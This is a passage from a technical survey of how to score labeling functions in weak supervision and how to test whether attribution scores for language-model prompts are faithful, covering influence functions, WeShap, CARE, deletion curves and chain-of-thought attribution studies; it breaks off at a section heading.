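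Each accuracy then becomes a weight, $\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$. In the example, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the first function votes for spam and the other two vote against, the total is $2.20 - 1.39 - 0.85 = -0.04$, which corresponds to a 49% probability of spam if both classes are equally common. Counting the three votes equally would give 33%.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to find mistakes in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. Four language models each write a query, and a set of labeling functions votes on whether the benchmark's reference query is correct, for example by comparing the results that two queries return. These functions are programmed checks on what the models wrote rather than prompts. On 298 tasks with verified labels, the full system reached an F1 of 91.9, against 89.0 for a majority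 vote of the four models. Some of that gain comes from a later stage that learns which models to trust on which kinds of query.

An accuracy weight sets how much a function's votes count in the label model, but it doesn't measure whether the function improves the end model. A prompt could be right 95% of the time and still add nothing if it only votes on comments that other prompts already label correctly. Measuring its contribution requires tracing its votes through the end model's training.

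### The source-aware influence function

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, estimate how the end model's error would change if one function's votes counted for slightly more in training. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Write each probable label as a sum over functions. With majority voting, the probability of class $c$ for item $i$ is the number of votes for $c$ divided by the number of votes cast. Function $j$ contributes a share $w_{ijc}$, which is zero if it abstained or voted for another class.
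2. Split the training loss in the same way. The end model, with parameters $\theta$, gives class $c$ a probability $f_\theta(x_i)_c$. Its loss is an average over items of terms $\ell_{ijc} = -w_{ijc} \ln f_\theta(x_i)_c$, summed over functions and classes.
3. Give one term a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training had stopped at parameters $\theta^*$ where the gradient of the loss was zero, and the extra weight moves that point. To a first approximation, the new parameters satisfy $H(\theta - \theta^*) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_{ijc} = 0$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The parameters therefore shift by $-\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell_{ijc}$.
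4. Multiply the shift by the gradient $g$ of the loss on a held-out item whose true label is available. Per unit of extra weight, that loss changes by

$$\phi_{ijc} = -\, g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_{ijc}$$

5. Add up $\phi_{ijc}$ over classes to score a single vote, or over both items and classes to score a whole labeling function.

A positive score means the votes are harmful, since giving them more weight raises the held-out loss. Suppose the end model has one parameter, with $g = 1$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla \ell_{ijc} = -0.4$. The score is then $-1 \times 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.2$. Deleting the term from a training set of 100 items corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/100$, so it should lower the held-out loss by about 0.002. This estimate is linear, so it is probably less reliable for deleting a function that votes on half the dataset than for deleting one vote.

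The split in step 1 works only if the label model adds up votes directly. Many label models combine them through exponentials, as softmax does. For these, Zhang and colleagues fit an additive label model that reproduces the original's labels as closely as possible and compute the scores from the additive model.

They tested the method on 13 datasets, and none of the labeling functions were prompts. Four datasets came with rules from the same benchmark that Smith and colleagues used, three had rules extracted from decision trees, and six had image classifiers trained on other styles of picture. One test measured how well the score ranked wrong votes above right ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With majority voting, the best version of the score averaged 0.88, while the strongest alternative, a comparison with similar labeled items, averaged 0.64. With two more elaborate label models, the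 best averages were 0.70 and 0.76. Removing harmful terms and retraining also lowered the end model's loss by 13% to 24% more than using an ordinary influence function, which can only remove whole training items.

A photograph of a dog that the end model misclassified as a golf club shows how much these scores depend on the label model. Under majority voting, the labeling function most responsible for the error was a classifier trained on quick sketches. Under the other two label models, it was a classifier trained on paintings in one case and on clip art in the other. The most responsible training image was the same for those two label models, so an explanation based only on training data would have missed the difference between them.

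### WeShap: an exact Shapley value for a simpler pipeline

The influence function measures the effect of a small change to the existing pipeline. Shapley values instead average a labeling function's contribution over every order in which the functions could be added. Calculating them for a real pipeline would mean retraining the label model and the end model for every subset of functions, which is infeasible with 100 functions. *WeShap* (Guan and Koudas, 2024) makes exact calculation possible by substituting a simpler pipeline, in which a majority vote labels the training items and the prediction for a new item is the average label of its $K$ nearest training items.

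Suppose that an item in a two-class task receives two correct votes and one wrong vote. With no votes, the label model gives the correct class a probability of $1/2$. With all three, the probability is $2/3$, so the votes have $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ to divide. A vote's effect depends on which votes came before it:

| Position in the order | Effect of a correct vote | Effect of the wrong vote |
|---|---|---|
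| First | $+1/2$ | $-1/2$ |
| Second | $+1/4$ on average | $-1/2$ |
| Third | $+1/6$ | $-1/3$ |
| Average | $11/36 \approx 0.306$ | $-4/9 \approx -0.444$ |

The $1/4$ is the average of two cases. A correct vote that arrives second adds nothing if the first vote was correct, because the probability is already 1, and adds $1/2$ if the first vote was wrong. The three scores are 0.306, 0.306 and −0.444, which sum to 0.167, the required $1/6$. A function that abstains gets zero.

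The true labels of the training items are unknown, so WeShap uses the known label of a nearby validation item instead. Suppose that a validation comment is spam and that $K = 2$. Its first neighbor is the item above, where prompts A and B vote for spam and prompt C votes against. Only A votes on the second neighbor, also for spam, and a lone correct vote scores $1/2$. Averaging over the two neighbors gives A a score of $(0.306 + 0.5)/2 = 0.403$, B a score of 0.153 and C a score of −0.222. These scores add up to 0.333, which is again the pipeline's gain over guessing, because the average label of the neighbors is $(2/3 + 1)/2 = 0.833$.

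The scores depend only on the numbers of correct and wrong votes, so a program can build a table of scores for every combination of the two, starting from the smallest counts. For 100 functions, this takes on the order of 10,000 steps. Guan and Koudas computed the scores within seconds on all nine datasets. Estimating Shapley values for the real pipeline, by sampling orders and retraining, took 5,300 times as long on average.

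Guan and Koudas's labeling functions were simple rules, not prompts: keywords for text, conditions on the columns of tables, and tags that an image service had assigned to photographs. They used the WeShap scores to remove individual votes that seemed harmful, then trained the pipeline on the remaining votes. End-model accuracy averaged 84.6%, 5.0 points higher than with the best earlier revision method and 11.2 points higher than with no revision. When they used WeShap only to discard whole functions instead of individual votes, average accuracy was 79.2%, about the same as with the sampled Shapley values.

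The method needs labeled validation items, both to compute the scores and to choose how many votes to discard. Several of the datasets had thousands of these items, and someone with that many labels might do well to train on them directly. But even with 50, revision raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average. The method also assumes that similar items have the same label. WeShap outperformed random scores at ranking functions by more on datasets where items of the same class lay close together (a correlation of 0.81 across datasets).

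A case study on detecting animals in photographs shows that these scores can identify a harmful rule even when it is right more often than not. One rule voted "no animal" whenever a picture had the tag "outdoor". It voted on 60% of the pictures and was right 66% of the time, yet its WeShap score was the lowest of all, at −0.022. Removing it raised the end model's accuracy from 93.4% to 94.1%.

| Score | Needs true labels? | What it measures | Functions in the studies |
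|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weight | No | How often a function's votes are right | Prompts (Smith and colleagues); programmed checks on model-written queries (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Source-aware influence | Yes, a held-out set | How a little more weight on a function's votes changes the end model's loss | Benchmark rules, decision-tree rules and image classifiers (Zhang and colleagues) |
| WeShap | Yes, a held-out set | A function's average contribution to the accuracy of a simplified pipeline | Keyword, table and image-tag rules (Guan and Koudas) |

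All three scores can be calculated without knowing how a function produced its votes, so they should apply to prompts too. But the evidence that influence and WeShap scores improve a pipeline comes from rules and small classifiers rather than prompts.

### Prompts that fail together

Prompts to the same language model can share errors because they all use the same weights, whereas keyword rules written by different people can fail for unrelated reasons. If the model doesn't recognize a slang term, every prompt that depends on it may fail on the same comment. If the model tends to answer "yes" whatever the question, all its yes-or-no prompts will lean toward "yes". In an extreme case, Smith and colleagues found that some prompts to the smaller InstructGPT models got the same answer for every item. They tried to reduce the bias by giving each prompt an empty input such as "N/A" and rescaling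 the answers by the resulting probabilities. For T0++, this raised F1 on marriages from 44.9 to 62.9 but lowered accuracy on YouTube comments from 95.4% to 92.0%.

Shared errors damage accuracy weights most directly, because the calculation estimates accuracy from agreement. Suppose one function is right 90% of the time, and the other two are paraphrases of a single prompt that always give the same vote and are right 70% of the time. The first function's $m$ with each paraphrase is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, while the paraphrases' $m$ with each other is 1. The formula then gives the first function $a_1 = \sqrt{0.32 \times 0.32 / 1} = 0.32$, an accuracy of 66%, and gives each paraphrase an accuracy of 100%, so the best function gets the lowest weight. Real paraphrases don't agree perfectly, but the error is in the same direction.

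Smith and colleagues report that their prompts usually made only weakly correlated mistakes. They measured how often each pair of prompts disagreed, were both right or were both wrong on YouTube comments. T0++ showed more disagreement and fewer joint errors than the InstructGPT models, and votes from Babbage, one of the InstructGPT models, were strongly correlated. This is useful evidence, but the rate of joint errors also depends on how often each prompt is wrong. Two independent prompts that are each wrong on 30% of items will both be wrong on 9% of them. To show that prompts to one model fail independently, one would have to compare their joint error rate with the rate expected if they were independent.

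Zhou and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using models from different families and companies. They calculate that if four models each have a 65% chance of being right and fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is at most 1.5%. If the four always failed together, the chance would be 35%, and for real models it is somewhere in between.

Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) drop the independence assumption in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*. They consider every assignment of label probabilities that fits the functions' observed behavior and the estimated limits on their error rates, and report the resulting range. A developer who planned to accept every label with a probability above 0.9 might learn that the true probability for that group lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

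### Separating quality from shared bias

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) go further and try to model the causes of shared errors among language models used as judges, which rate answers or choose the better of two. If many judges prefer long answers, averaging their ratings will not cancel that preference. CARE therefore treats each rating as the result of the answer's true quality, one or more hidden biases that affect several judges, and noise.

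The method starts with the covariance matrix of the judges' ratings and inverts it. In the inverse, the entry for two judges is zero if their ratings have no linear relationship once the other judges' ratings are taken into account. CARE writes the inverse as

$$\Theta = S - L$$

where $S$ has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate the whole matrix, and it represents the hidden causes that act on many judges at once. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, extracts the patterns in $L$, takes the strongest to be quality and weights the judges accordingly. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no labels and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups with as few direct links between them as possible. From the way ratings vary together across all three groups, it estimates the typical ratings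 for each combination of high or low quality with the bias present or absent.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six benchmarks with numerical ratings. The largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, where the error fell by 26.8%, from 0.851 with a majority vote to 0.623. However, a simple average of the ratings had an error of 0.686, and CARE improved on that by about 9%. On the six benchmarks with labels or preferences, either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the most accurate on five. But on SHP, a set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor reached 69.5% accuracy and CARE-SVD only 54.3%, below every older method in the comparison. The researchers also chose the method's settings by performance on a validation set, so the experiments still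 used some labels.

To check whether the hidden factors CARE found meant anything, the researchers added two artificial judges, programs that responded to an answer's length or to certain words. One of these programs had a loading, or strength of association, of 0.74 on the second factor. Its loading on the factor that CARE labeled as quality was only 0.10, compared with 0.34 for each of two human raters. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, also loaded heavily on the second factor, at 0.60, which suggests that it was partly rating length.

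The judges in these experiments were different models given the same prompt. Applying CARE to several prompts for one model would be riskier, because its rule for identifying quality assumes that quality is the strongest thing the judges have in common. Prompts to one model also share that model's overall impression of the item, right or wrong, which CARE could easily misidentify as quality. In a simulation where a bias dominated the similarities between pairs of judges, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it was given the correct grouping of judges and a few labeled items. A small set of human labels, or some hand-written rules among the prompts, would probably help distinguish quality from the model's overall impression.

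### Identical votes, identical scores

A labeling function's score is calculated from its votes, so it can't show what happened inside the language model that produced them. Suppose a model answers one spam prompt by working out what the commenter wants, and answers another by checking for a web address. If every spam comment in the dataset contains a web address and no other comment does, the two prompts may produce identical votes. WeShap must then give them identical scores, by the symmetry property of Shapley values. The two prompts also agree equally often with every other function, so a label model has no basis for giving them different accuracy weights, and with equal weights their influence scores are also equal. Their votes would differ only when spammers stopped including addresses.

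A prompt's wording does not reliably show what the model does with it. One of the benchmark's rules searches YouTube comments for variations of "check out". Smith and colleagues translated it into a prompt that asks whether the comment contains those words. The rule was always right when it voted for spam, and it found 45% of the spam. The prompt was right in 76% of its votes for spam and found 58% of the spam, because T0++ also said "yes" to some comments that expressed a similar idea in other words. The prompt's score therefore measures T0++'s looser reading of the question rather than a literal search for the words.

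A low score may also come from how answers are mapped to labels rather than from the model's reasoning. For the marriage task, Smith and colleagues used a prompt that asks whether two people are family members, and mapped "yes" to a vote against marriage. This mapping makes sense for the original rule, which looked for words such as "father" and "sister". But husbands and wives are family members too, so a correct "yes" about a married couple becomes a wrong vote, and a better model might even get a lower score.

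A prompt's WeShap score can also change when the way the model processes the prompt does not. If a prompt casts the only vote on an item and is correct, its score for that item is 0.5. Adding an exact copy of the prompt reduces the original's score to 0.25. This drop is right for a measure of value to the pipeline, because the second copy adds nothing.

To find out why a prompt produced a particular vote, an analyst can use the earlier methods for single outputs. The natural target is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", with a score for each word of the comment. In the spam example, the web address might score high under one prompt and the request under the other. If the scores are faithful to the model's behavior, that would be a first sign that the two prompts work differently.

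## Checking whether scores match the model's behavior

If a word's importance score is right, changing the word should change the model's output by a corresponding amount. Most ways of testing this only require running the model again, but the test must use the same settings as the scores. Nguyen's rule is to change only the units that could receive a score, hold fixed whatever the method held fixed, and measure the same target. If the scores explain a stored response, the analyst should measure the log-probability of that response again after each change, because letting the model write a new response would test something else.

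### Checking the total

Integrated gradients and DeltaTrace should produce scores that add up to a measured difference, so the quickest check is to add them up. The total can be far off on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative sub-networks (experts) in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to such a model on 60 factual questions. With 20 points on the path, the median error was 56% of the difference that the scores should have added up to. Using more points should reduce the error, but it was 121% with 50 points and 47% with 200.

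The main cause was that the choice of experts can change abruptly along the path from the reference to the input, and gradients don't capture these jumps. When Nguyen used the experts chosen for the real input along the whole path, the error was 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. The same code gave almost exact totals on a linear model, so an ordinary bug is unlikely.

Scores that don't add up to the output difference can't be read as shares of it, though their ranking may still be useful. A correct total is weak evidence that the scores match the model's behavior, because a method that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every prompt would also produce one.

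### Deletion curves, RISE and MAS

A deletion curve shows how the target falls as the analyst removes or masks units, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the curve drops early. To compare prompts, one rescales the target so that it runs from 1 for the full prompt to 0 when all the scored units are gone:

$$h_k = \frac{F_k - F_{\text{none}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{none}}}$$

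Here $F_k$ is the target after $k$ steps. The RISE deletion score is the area under this curve. With $K$ equal steps, it is

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + \dots + h_{K-1} + \frac{h_K}{2}\right)$$

Lower is better. The name comes from *RISE* (2018), a method for explaining image classifiers whose evaluation used such curves.

The train prompt is a convenient example because the value of every combination of its sentences is already known. The Shapley values for sentences A, B and C were 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0, so the deletion order is B, C, A. Deleting B lowers $v$ from 3 to 1. Deleting C as well leaves $v$ at 1, because A still rules out the morning. Deleting A then lowers it to 0.

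| Deleted so far | $h$ | Share of Shapley scores remaining | $h$ plus gap | Share of leave-one-out scores remaining | $h$ plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The RISE score is $(0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.39$.

RISE depends only on the ranking. Magnitude aligned scoring, or MAS, also tests the sizes of the scores. After each deletion, it compares $h$ with the share of the total score that belongs to the units still in the prompt, and adds the gap to $h$. The area under the new curve is the MAS score. The Shapley values have a MAS score of $(0.5 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.50$. The leave-one-out scores (0, 2 and 2) have the same RISE score as the Shapley values, 0.39, but a worse MAS score of 0.56, because they give A a score of 0 although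 A alone still supplies a third of the gain after B and C are deleted.

Liang and colleagues count only positive scores in these shares and rescale the final curve to run from 0 to 1, which changes nothing here. Pan and colleagues' printed formula for MAS uses the share removed instead of the share remaining. This is probably a slip, because the formula as printed would penalize scores that track the output perfectly. *FRInGe* (2026), which applies MAS to images, also uses the remaining share for deletion.

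Deleting tokens one at a time would take thousands of forward passes on a long prompt. Pan and colleagues mask 5% of the tokens per step, which takes 20 forward passes regardless of the prompt's length. An insertion curve instead starts from the masked prompt and restores the highest-ranked units first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The natural way to test contrastive scores is to change the top-ranked tokens and check whether the model's preference between the two named tokens reverses. Tan and colleagues tried this on 60 model failures. With AttnLRP and another version of relevance propagation, these changes corrected the model's choice in every case, after about two tokens on average. With plain gradients, they failed to correct it in some cases.

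### Planted evidence and random rankings

Sometimes the analyst knows which part of the prompt the answer must have come from. RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, hides sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" among unrelated essays and asks for the number. A model is very unlikely to guess the number, so a correct answer must depend on the planted sentence. Planted-evidence recall is the share of planted tokens that rank among the highest by attribution score, typically in the top 10%.

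This measure can give a good method a low score for two reasons. It counts every token of the planted sentence equally, although the model may need only X and Y. The prompt may also contain more evidence than fits in the top 10% of tokens. Pan and colleagues' prompts are 1,024 tokens long, so the top 10% is about 102 tokens. If a prompt contains eight planted sentences of 20 tokens each, even a perfect ranking recovers only 64% of the planted tokens.

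Recall also depends on which tokens are ranked. On one task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, AttnLRP's recall with a 10% limit was 21% in Pan and colleagues' tests and 83% in Liang and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the passage, leaving out the rest of the prompt. That could explain much of the gap, since relevance propagation often gives large scores to special tokens.

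In a stricter version, described by Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label. After confirming that the trained model relies on the shortcut, they check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. This removes the doubt about whether the model used the shortcut, but it requires training a model specifically for the test.

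These numbers need a baseline to be meaningful. RISE is 0.5 if the target falls in a straight line as tokens are removed, but a random order can do better or worse. In the train example, the six possible orders average 0.43, so the Shapley order's 0.39 is a small improvement. Nguyen compared integrated gradients with five random orders for each generated token, changing 12 positions. Integrated gradients did better on 91% of tokens by deletion and 78% by insertion. This was on the same mixture-of-experts model for which its totals were far off. The size of the error in the total was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking did (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). A wrong total alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a ranking if the ranking is all an analyst needs.

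### Seven methods on 1,243 examples

Liang and colleagues published a comparison of DeltaTrace with six other methods in October 2026. They used 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released: 1,000 synthetic retrieval and variable-tracking prompts, 100 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and 143 questions that require combining facts. The model was Qwen3-8B, and Pan and colleagues had kept only responses with correct answers. Besides DeltaTrace, FlashTrace and AttnLRP, the comparison included:

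- perturbation, which is leave-one-out masking
- ReAGent, which replaces words with alternatives from a second model
- context length probing, which measures how a prediction changes as more of the context becomes visible
- information flow routes, the tracing method that FlashTrace extends

In the table, multi-query tasks require the numbers attached to several keys, and multi-value tasks require several numbers attached to one key. Recall is calculated for the top 10% of tokens.

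| Task | RISE: DeltaTrace | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: perturbation | Recall: DeltaTrace | Recall: FlashTrace | Recall: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query, 2 keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 67% | 46% | 39% |
| Multi-query, 4 keys | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.239 | 47% | 40% | 9% |
| Multi-query, 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.499 | 14% | 8% | 1% |
| Multi-value, 2 values | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 78% | 53% | 25% |
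| Multi-value, 8 values | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.351 | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| MATH | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.380 | – | – | – |
| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.249 | – | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. Its largest lead over FlashTrace was on MATH, where the other six methods all scored between 0.349 and 0.388. FlashTrace had the best RISE score on all three multi-query tasks. Some of the leads are too small to matter, such as on one variable-tracking task where DeltaTrace scored 0.1013 and information flow routes scored 0.1018.

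DeltaTrace also had the highest recall on all ten synthetic tasks, including the multi-query ones where its RISE scores were worse than FlashTrace's. On those tasks it found more of the planted tokens, but masking the tokens FlashTrace ranked highest made the response improbable sooner. Liang and colleagues found the same disagreement between recall and RISE on all three multi-query tasks when they repeated the comparison on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, so it probably isn't chance. Recall gives full credit for the filler words in a planted sentence, and RISE doesn't. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining facts, Liang and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked sentences included every supporting fact. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 questions and DeltaTrace on 41.

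Perturbation did poorly, but on the synthetic tasks Pan and colleagues masked whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score. They did this to save time, since masking one token at a time would have needed about a thousand runs per prompt. Their test is therefore weak evidence about token-level leave-one-out.

### Why the deletion test favors some methods

The deletion test in this comparison replaces tokens with end-of-text tokens and measures the log-probability of the full response, including the reasoning. DeltaTrace uses the same filler token and target, so the total it divides among the tokens is exactly the drop between the two ends of the deletion curve. The test can still reveal a bad division, because the shape of the curve between the ends depends on the ranking. But DeltaTrace has an advantage over a method that uses a different reference or explains a different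 output.

Pan and colleagues ran most of DeltaTrace's competitors on the answer tokens alone, averaged the scores, and then tested those scores on the reasoning and answer together. On a MATH problem, the answer may be a single number at the end of a page of working. Words that shaped the working but not that number would correctly get low scores, but the test would count those scores as errors. Part of DeltaTrace's lead on MATH may come from this mismatch. A fairer comparison would give every method the same target, or score each method on the target it explained without ranking the methods against each other.

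The circularity goes beyond matching settings, because a method can also be optimized for the test itself. In the train example, deleting the sentences in the order B, A, C gives the best possible RISE score, 0.28. Deleting B and then A leaves only C, which adds nothing by itself. But A is the only sentence that is unnecessary in the full prompt, and neither Shapley values nor leave-one-out would rank it above C. A program that searched for the most damaging sequence of deletions could score better than both methods on RISE without better explaining what each sentence contributes. The ContextCite paper tests how well its method predicts the effects of random deletions, which gives the method a similar advantage because its scores are fitted to random deletions.

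Deletion tests, like the removal methods, give the model unnatural inputs. Halfway along the curve, half of the scored text is filler. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that the model's poor performance on such inputs can account for the entire drop in the output. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked features from the training data, trained a new model, and checked whether it did worse than after random removals, but retraining a large language model for every step of a curve isn't feasible.

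A more practical remedy is to replace words with other plausible words, which keeps the prompts readable. Shilpika and colleagues replaced each prompt token in turn with alternatives to which the model assigned high probability, and counted how often the model still gave its original response word for word. It did so less often when the replaced token had a high score. However, the experiment covered only seven prompts on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. It is also circular, because the scores average over the same kinds of replacements.

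The choice of tokens to delete can also change which attribution method scores better. Yuan and colleagues tested attribution on a model that reasons about images. On one benchmark, AttnLRP had a slightly better deletion score than FlashTrace when the researchers masked only image patches (0.384 against 0.394, where lower is better). FlashTrace scored better when they masked words as well (0.204 against 0.219).

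### When methods disagree

Even methods that pass these tests may rank the features of the same prompt differently. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In another study they cite, changing only the reference for integrated gradients, from all zeros to an average input, could reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

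Some disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for lexical bias, a systematic preference for certain words or punctuation marks, and position bias, a preference for certain places in the text. It finds that these biases can depend on the method, the type of model and the random seed. To check for position bias, an analyst can move a high-scoring sentence to another part of the prompt where its meaning stays the same and see whether the high score moves with it.

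Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave sentence A scores of 0 and 0.5, and both were correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a sequence of checks before drawing any conclusion:

1. Confirm that the methods explain the same target and score the same units.
2. Compare their references and their treatment of missing units.
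3. Rerun each method with more samples or more path points to see how much of the disagreement is approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if it survives the first three checks.

If the two methods still disagree, it is better to test the disputed unit directly than to average the scores, which would hide the disagreement. For example, if one method gives "in each" a high score and the other gives it a score near zero, the analyst can delete the phrase, reword it, or replace it with "in total", and measure the change in the logit difference between "7" and "2". These three extra runs show what those particular edits do. Units that every method ranks highly are safer to report without further testing, although methods that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

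The tests also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that a method ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness often ranks lowest by another. They recommend reporting several measures and any conflicts between them, as Liang and colleagues do in their tables for the multi-query tasks.

### Randomizing the weights

A heat map might highlight numbers and rare words in any prompt, whatever the model has learned. To check for this, the analyst replaces the model's weights with random values, all at once or one layer at a time, and recomputes the scores for the same prompt and stored response. The scores should change substantially. If they still highlight "3", "4" and "5" in the pens problem, they reflect the text or the network's design and can't be evidence about the trained model.

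Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers. According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed, although its pictures look convincing. In a companion test, researchers train a second model on shuffled labels and check that the scores change, but this is rarely practical for a large language model. The weight test doesn't work on self-reported scores, because a model with random weights writes gibberish.

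Passing the weight test is necessary but not sufficient. Random scores would pass it easily because they would change every time, but they would fail the comparison with random rankings.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose the scores for the pens problem produce a steep deletion curve, outperform random orders, give similar results with a different filler token, and change when the model's weights are randomized. The analyst can then say that masking the high-scoring words makes this response much less probable to this model. This shows behavioral faithfulness for one kind of change and one target. It may not hold for replacing "5" with "6", for the logit difference between "7" and "2", or for a reworded problem.

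A check that covers only the tested changes can miss discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the odd inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the resulting explanations look fair. A deletion test built on similar inputs could miss the discrimination in the same way. Realistic edits, such as changing only an applicant's name, would be more likely to expose it.

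## What scores over the prompt have shown about reasoning

Researchers have used importance scores to study why written reasoning helps a model, which parts of a worked example matter, and what goes wrong when a model fails. Most findings are about information use, meaning which parts of the prompt the output depends on. A few are about the mechanism, and those rest on interventions inside the model as well as on scores.

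### Chain of thought and the words of the question

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) expected chain-of-thought prompting to raise the scores of the important words in a question. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL, on 50 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of movie reviews, whether a coin is still heads up after two people flip it or leave it alone, short school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Every prompt began with eight example questions. Standard prompts gave only the answer to each example, while chain-of-thought prompts gave a short explanation before the answer.

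Wu and colleagues computed four scores per word for the first token of the model's answer, using ordinary and contrastive versions of gradient times input and a gradient norm. On the two-option tasks, the contrastive alternative was the opposite answer. On the other tasks, it was the correct answer, and they computed contrastive scores only when the model was wrong.

They ran three experiments:

1. They marked the relevant words in every question by hand and compared the sizes of the scores. With GPT-J, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of these words on all four datasets and with all four methods, the opposite of what they had expected.
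2. They rewrote the coin and mathematics questions with different sentence structures but the same meaning. The average score of the relevant words changed less between the two versions with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. GPT-Neo on the coin questions was an exception.
3. They ran five questions from each dataset 20 times with random sampling. The scores of the relevant words generally clustered more tightly with chain-of-thought prompting.

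Wu and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model process the question more stably, which may help it answer consistently. This claim is about how the model uses information, since the scores measure how sensitive the answer is to each word.

However, there was little successful reasoning to explain. Chain-of-thought prompting generally doesn't raise accuracy in models as small as GPT-J, which solved one of the 50 mathematics problems with standard prompting and two with chain of thought. The exception was movie reviews, where correct answers rose from 25 to 32. But half of the reviews were positive, so a model would also get 25 right by always giving the same answer.

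The relevant words for mathematics were mostly numbers and operations, but for reviews and common sense the researchers used their own judgment to choose them. Their choices probably don't explain the fall in scores, because the scores of other words fell too. Wu and colleagues propose that the scores fell because the explanations make the text longer, so the model spreads its attention over more tokens. Gradients don't have to add up to a fixed total, but attention weights sum to one, so each token gets less weight on average in a longer text.

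Another possibility is that the question affects the answer through the written reasoning, as Yuan and colleagues describe in models that reason about images. Wu and colleagues hold the explanation's text fixed when they compute their scores, so the scores don't measure how "flips the coin" influences the model to write that the coin "was flipped 2 times". A lower score for the question's words therefore doesn't show that the question mattered less.

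### Are the scores steadier, or only smaller?

Smaller scores usually vary less in absolute terms. Suppose a word scores 8, 10 and 12 in three runs, a standard deviation of 2. If chain-of-thought prompting only divided every score by five, the scores would be 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. They would cluster more tightly on a plot, but the standard deviation would still be 20% of the average.

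Wu and colleagues plot raw scores. They point out that the chain-of-thought plot for reworded mathematics problems has a much smaller vertical range, and take this as further support for their conclusion. But uniform shrinkage of the scores would also produce a smaller range. The GPT-Neo exception suggests that shrinkage isn't the full explanation, since GPT-Neo's scores on the coin questions became smaller without becoming steadier under rewording.

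Dividing the standard deviation by the average would settle the matter for gradient norms, which can't be negative. It works badly for gradient times input, because positive and negative scores can average out to nearly zero. A better measure for both is each word's share of the total:

$$q_{ir} = \frac{|s_{ir}|}{\sum_{j \in Q} |s_{jr}|}$$

Here $s_{ir}$ is the score of word $i$ in run $r$, and $Q$ is a fixed set of words from the question. Dividing every score by five leaves the shares unchanged. Leaving the explanation out of $Q$ also stops the shares from falling just because the text is longer. If the shares varied less with chain-of-thought prompting, the scale of the scores could not fully explain the steadiness. Adding irrelevant text as long as the explanation to the standard prompt would also help separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

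A further problem with the resampling experiment is that the text before the answer is nearly always the same with standard prompting, because the model writes "The answer is" and then the answer. When that text is the same, the ordinary scores can differ only if the model chooses a different answer token, which changes the target. On the five mathematics questions, GPT-J gave between 9 and 16 different answers in 20 runs. With chain of thought, the explanation varies as well, so the experiment compares the effect of changing the target with the effect of changing both the target and the text. Comparing only runs that ended in the same answer would be fairer, although the ordinary scores would then barely vary with standard prompting.

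### Later studies of larger models

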